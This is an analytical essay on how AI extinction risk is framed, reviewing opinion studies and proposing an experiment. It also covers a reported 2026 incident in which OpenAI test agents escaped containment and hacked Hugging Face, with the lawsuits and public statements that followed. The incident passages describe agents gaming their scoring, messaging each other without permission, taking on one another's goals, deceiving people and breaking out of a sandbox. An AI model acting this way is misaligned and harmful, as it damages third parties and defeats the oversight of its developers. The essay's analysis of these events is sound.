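Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection, later raised by Lennard, that such warnings distract people from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

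The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

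This is good evidence that an ordinary reader can worry about both present and catastrophic harms. It does not fully answer Lennard, who also complained about what executives get to talk about and what they avoid. A survey of readers cannot measure that. The researchers recruited participants from Prolific, an online panel, and balanced them only for gender and political leaning. The participants answered between February and June 2024 and thought present harms much more likely than catastrophic ones. Two years of faster progress and some well-publicised accidents may have changed that.

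People can be worried without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

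The method forces people to choose, which prevents them from calling everything important. But it measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and an unlucky choice of message could have done the same to existential risk. Respondents only said what would move them, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

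Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by people's reluctance to think about their own death. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI, and their own finding that messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well is evidence against it, since those messages also bring death to mind. Their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, is more convincing. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas the nuclear campaigners of the 1950s could appeal to an audience that remembered bombed cities. If so, a familiar comparison might help by giving people something to picture. People can picture an alien fleet because they have seen one in films, though they may also dismiss it for that reason.

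A longer argument may be more persuasive than a slogan. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

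People chose from seven bands, and the median estimate rose by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

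The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about the end of the world, and 93% of the 89 people already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no comparison group. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed. The speaker was one of the two people who reported the results.

The survey question also asked people to assume that AI companies carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the 70% is an estimate of what happens if nobody stops the companies.

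### Human-made and natural disasters

The most useful evidence on urgency is indirect. *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on how people judge the same damage from different causes. For example, people thought the deaths of a given number of birds were worse if humans had caused them than if nature had. They had stronger feelings about the human cause, and those feelings accounted for the difference.

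This gives some support to the species-suicide framing. If people mind a disaster more when humans cause it, then a speaker who says that we are doing this to ourselves should cause more concern than one who describes something that is simply on its way. But an alien invasion, unlike a storm, is deliberate, and people may resent an attack at least as much as an oil spill. Disapproval of a disaster also differs from urgency, the belief that somebody must act soon. People can be furious about an oil spill and still think that the clean-up can wait.

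### A direct test

None of these experiments compares the suicide race with the alien fleet. A test could give everyone the same scenario of about 200 words, in which several companies are trying to build superintelligence, some researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, others think the danger is remote, and governments have not agreed on what to do. Only the opening sentence would vary, because the crime studies suggest that a metaphor has the most influence at the start. Each participant would get one of six openings at random.

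| Image | Opening that names no company | Opening that names the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide race | Humanity is in a suicide race to superintelligence. | AI companies are in a suicide race to superintelligence. |
| Alien fleet | Superintelligence is like an alien fleet on its way to Earth. | AI companies are bringing superintelligence to Earth like an alien fleet. |
| None | Superintelligence may be on its way. | AI companies may be on their way to superintelligence. |

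The right-hand column is there because speakers who use these images also differ in whether they mention a builder. Without that column, nobody could tell whether readers blamed the companies less because of the alien image or because the sentence left the companies out. The bottom row adds the plain version that the original crime study lacked.

To measure blame, the researchers should ask for a separate score from 0 to 100 for the companies, governments, the public and the AI, because blame for all four can rise or fall together. They should also ask who would have caused the catastrophe and who ought to prevent it, since a reader might blame one party, name another as the cause and expect a third to prevent it. To measure urgency, they could ask how soon governments should act and how the problem ranks against others, such as climate change. To measure perceived control, they could ask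 how likely people would be to prevent the catastrophe if they tried.

The policy question should make people choose one option from a list that includes an international treaty to stop, national licences for AI companies, spending on defences, research on living alongside superintelligence, and doing nothing. Researchers could then let participants send a real message to their representative. Because sending a message takes a few minutes, researchers would learn more from it than from a promise.

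Suppose half the readers of one version choose a treaty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in another version, the researchers would need about 390 people for each version, or some 2,300 in all. To detect a rise to only 55%, they would need about 1,600 for each version, or roughly 9,400 in all, which is still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers should publish their predictions and coding rules in advance, and ask the same people the same questions again two weeks later. The test would be worth running in China as well as the United States, because a treaty would need both countries.

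If the framings work as their critics and defenders suppose, readers of the fleet versions should feel less able to prevent the catastrophe and choose defences more often. Readers of the suicide versions should blame people more than the AI, and prefer a treaty. Naming the companies should concentrate blame on them whichever image is used, and could well matter more than the choice between aliens and suicide. If so, a speaker who wanted to hold the companies responsible could use either image, as long as they named who was building the AI.

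## The framings in courts, treaties and politics, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's accident of July 2026 gave many people the same events to describe. Hundreds of the company's AI agents escaped a test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, though Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

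### Agents or company

Booth's headline makes OpenAI the subject, but his opening sentence is about the models, which "broke containment, and attacked a real company". Most other accounts focus mainly on either the company or the models.

OpenAI's accounts tend to place responsibility on the models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the company called the incident a "warning shot" to itself and the world, according to Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (2026). It blamed four patterns of behaviour: the agents gamed their scoring, kept at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. On a later page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI traced the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve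 hard tasks" and described developers as people who "may not have anticipated" the results.

People normally fire a warning shot on purpose, at someone else who still has time to change course. Here OpenAI's own agents accidentally hit a company that had done nothing to need a warning, so OpenAI would be unwise to tell that company that they had both received one. But the phrase is reasonable as a forecast, since a worse accident could follow, and OpenAI did not invent it. Booth found in July that many people were already using it.

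Other writers focused on what the company did. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Muncaster quotes Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software firm Semgrep, who pointed out that the AI "didn't rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails" or decide to carry on, all of which humans did.

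In the most damaging account, *The New York Times* reported in September that two employees had emailed OpenAI's executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If that is right, OpenAI was like the woman who puts off a cheap repair after the plumber has warned her about the hose.

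Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the newspaper's account and adds that "so-called rogue agents" really do what people programmed them to do. This goes too far, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR found that 1,206 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages. An account that leaves out the agents' choices cannot explain why the tests needed watching so closely. OpenAI can be at fault for an attack it never ordered, so Marcus does not need the claim.

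The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release on behalf of 15 states, overcorrects in another way. It says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI describes the main model involved as for internal research only. OpenAI allegedly failed to contain the agents, which is a different fault from selling a dangerous product.

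People can describe the agents as actors without excusing anyone. Julie Nicholson, who works for the technology firm Advania UK, told Muncaster that she was struck by "how human the AI agent's behavior became", and that the agent "chose to deceive people". She then recommended that organisations sort out their governance and security before they adopt AI widely, which is a job for managers.

### Why a court needs a name

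California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the hacking of Hugging Face. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers dismiss "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and allege that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". They blame OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. They also write of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as though the company had done the hacking itself.

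California alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger and could have acted differently, the two things that blame usually requires. It says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says the company could have monitored the tests properly, as it had assured the public it did, and that it deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments.

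OpenAI has a partial answer to the last point. Testing whether a model can hack requires switching off the training that makes it refuse, or the test will measure only the refusal. But virologists who work with live viruses accept that the laboratory must then be more secure, and California complains that OpenAI's was not. Saying that nobody could have predicted this particular attack would not help OpenAI much either, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, and a break-in is an obvious risk of software that can break in.

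The case title names "The People of the State of California" as the plaintiff and the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100" as the defendants. The Does are placeholders for people or companies whose names the plaintiff does not yet know. A court can wait for a name, but it eventually needs one, because a defendant has to receive the papers, answer the allegations and obey the judge. Humanity as a whole cannot do any of this, so a court cannot hold "we" responsible. If AI catastrophe were literally species suicide, the People would also be among the defendants in their own case.

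The agents would make equally poor defendants because they own nothing and have no legal standing. A judge who wanted a model deleted would have to order OpenAI to delete it. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told reporters that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

California's lawyers also reject the remedy implied by the alien framing, in which people at risk build their own defenses. They argue that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. They treat the danger as one that the companies can be required to fix.

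*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives some evidence for this, noting that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests.

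A common practice can still be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because working radios would have warned the crews, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. The court reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's reply therefore supports suing other companies as well more than it supports leaving OpenAI alone.

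Johnson also describes California's claim that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by withholding details of other incidents. Outsiders need a company's records to tell what it knew. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports the charge of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the public at large, such as a factory fouling a town's air. The charge suits the gamble framing well because the victims never consented.

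In June the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over harms that the state attributes to ChatGPT, including harms to children, and sought to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The state's lawyers blame an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and to make a fortune. AI executives usually cite the race to explain why they cannot stop, but the state presents it as a motive.

### Warnings as evidence

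Four days before California sued, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a much more ambitious case in the same court against seven legal entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits begin with the agents as the subject, writing that they "escaped" and "hacked". By the fourth paragraph, the nonprofits have made the companies the subject, writing that "Defendants must be stopped."

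Much of the nonprofits' opening comes from the defendants' own leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits also quote Elon Musk on "summoning the demon". Most listeners had thought about the demon when they heard this metaphor, but as evidence it concerns the person doing the summoning, and Musk now runs one of the companies in the case.

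The nonprofits comment that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They use the quotations to prove both that the leaders knew of a danger and how large it is. The quotations are excellent evidence of what the leaders knew, but much weaker evidence of the size of the danger. Amodei's 25% is a guess rather than a measurement. But the nonprofits also cite independent experts and recent accidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

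The case may also discourage executives from speaking openly about risks. If every candid warning ends up in a complaint, company lawyers will advise against giving any, and the public will know less. But it would be worse to let a warning excuse the company that gives it. A carmaker who announces that his brakes may fail deserves some credit for honesty, but he still has to stop selling the cars.

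The nonprofits want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems by themselves, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They have good reason to ask for an order rather than damages, since nobody would be left to pay or collect damages after an extinction. But under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice in question, so a group that fears extinction must first show a smaller loss it has already suffered. The state does not have to meet that requirement when it sues, which makes it easier for Bonta to bring a case.

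Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, quotes the nonprofits' complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat developing unsafe products "as inevitable". The nonprofits are attacking the habit of discussing AI as something that will arrive whatever anyone does, which the alien framing encourages.

### The Pope on personhood

A company could escape some of this responsibility if the law treated its AI as a person. At Davos, Harari asked leaders whether they would recognise AIs, which he called "immigrants", as legal persons. Suppose a delivery firm could register each of its vans as a legal person with £100 to its name. A pedestrian injured by a van might then have to sue the van, which could pay only £100, instead of the firm.

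Pope Leo XIV made a similar objection on 30 October 2026. He told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also wanted humans to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

His warning is most convincing about personhood like the van's, which would let an owner shift a debt to something that cannot pay it. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by making the owner insure the AI, but making the owner liable would be simpler. Rights are a separate matter. The law protects a dog from cruelty and still makes its owner pay when it bites. A government could likewise protect an AI from mistreatment, if it found reason to, without excusing the company that built it.

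The Pope thought people already knew many of the right ethical principles for AI but lacked the institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

### What the statements ask, and of whom

International institutions need agreed wording, and since 2023 scientists and campaigners have written several short texts that might provide it. The best known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

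This sentence identifies no one as causing the risk and requires no one to stop, which helps to explain why Altman and Amodei could sign it beside Hinton. Its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war also point to different treaties. A pandemic mostly arrives from somewhere else, as an alien would, and governments have agreed under the International Health Regulations to watch for outbreaks and report them. Nuclear war is something people do to each other, so the main treaty on nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, forbids most of its members to acquire them. A diplomat could cite the 2023 sentence in support of either a duty to report or a duty not to build.

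The superintelligence statement of October 2025, organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, is much more definite. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The short preamble identifies leading AI companies as the ones pursuing superintelligence. These companies must stop, and by implication governments must make them. The scientific condition fits the suicide race framing, in which nobody can control the AI that wins. The condition about public support fits the gamble framing, and would still apply if engineers solved the control problem.

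A treaty on these lines could borrow from the Biological Weapons Convention, in which "Each State Party" undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop" biological weapons. The phrase "Each State Party" is as useful as the promise itself, because it replaces "we" with a list of governments, any of which the others can accuse of breaking its promise. Each government must also forbid the work on its own territory, which extends the ban to companies there.

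The title of the September 2026 joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, presents frontier models, the most capable ones, as the thing that needs controlling. A company could endorse that wording and keep building models. The wording would suit a containment treaty comparable to the 1980 convention on nuclear material, whose members may keep the material but must guard it in transit. A treaty that used the word "control" would have to specify whether the developer, a national regulator or an international inspector was responsible for it. After the Hugging Face attack, few people would be content with the developer alone.

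In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the ground that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The center's 2023 sentence had named no company, and Anthropic's chief executive could sign it. He could hardly have signed the 2026 statement without resigning. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

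The newer statement clearly blames Anthropic but does not specify a remedy. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. People who disagree about whether AI should slow down or speed up can still agree that a company is not doing what it preaches. The statement also does not discuss Anthropic's rivals, and it is not clear that a reader who switched to one of them would make anyone safer.

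### Trump and the case for winning

On 14 September, Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He was denying that there was anything to assign blame for, but calling the fears a hoax still implied that someone was deceiving the public. The people spreading it would have to include several of the executives whose companies he wanted to win the AI race.

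By early November Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These views are consistent if he means guardrails that companies mostly set for themselves. Swenson notes that Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves, and that the Democrats, who stress the need for regulation, won back Congress in November.

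In Trump's version, the outsider to fear is China, and there are good arguments for this view. An order from a judge in San Francisco would bind five American developers but nobody in China. If Chinese companies carried on, the world would face much the same danger, and Americans would have less say in managing it. Anyone who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore has reason to refuse a halt that applies to only one side. A halt would also delay any medicines AI might help find, and patients who died waiting for them would be victims too, though no lawsuit would name them.

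These arguments are much stronger against the nonprofits' demand for a freeze than against California's position. Bonta wants OpenAI to guard its experiments. The United States does not get ahead of China by letting one of its AI companies break into another. More secure tests might even help it compete, since agents that can get out may also leave a way in for foreign spies. The arguments also don't count against a treaty that binds both countries, unless the treaty is impossible to enforce.

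### Which policies follow

California and the nonprofits describe events in nearly the same way. Both name companies, say that those companies knew the danger, and sued under the same unfair competition law. But California's lawyers write that AI has great potential if companies develop it safely, while the nonprofits want development of more capable systems to stop. They differ because the nonprofits think no realistic plan for controlling such systems exists, and California has not taken that position.

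Blaming a company supports making it pay and take more care, but does not by itself support a ban. Supporting a ban also requires believing that the danger is too great to manage, that the builders can stop, and that either others will stop too or stopping alone is still worthwhile. Neither the image of alien invasion nor that of species suicide includes these beliefs. A person can hold them while talking about aliens, as Yudkowsky does. Another can talk about a suicide race but reject the last belief because China would cheat, and so might prefer sabotage to a treaty.

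Taken literally, the images are more useful for ruling policies out than for choosing them. The image of an alien fleet rules out a ban, and the image of a demon rules out a licence to summon it. The gamble framing rules out going ahead without asking the people at risk, but gives no further reason to object if they agree.

Defenders of the alien framing can avoid its literal conclusion by comparing AI to an invasive species instead of extraterrestrials. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, governments agreed, as far as possible, to "prevent the introduction of" alien species that threaten ecosystems, and to control or eradicate those already present. Prevention makes sense because foreign species often arrive with human help. In 1935 Australian sugar scientists brought cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging their crops. The toads largely ignored the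 beetles and spread across the north of the country, and it is easy to identify who introduced them.
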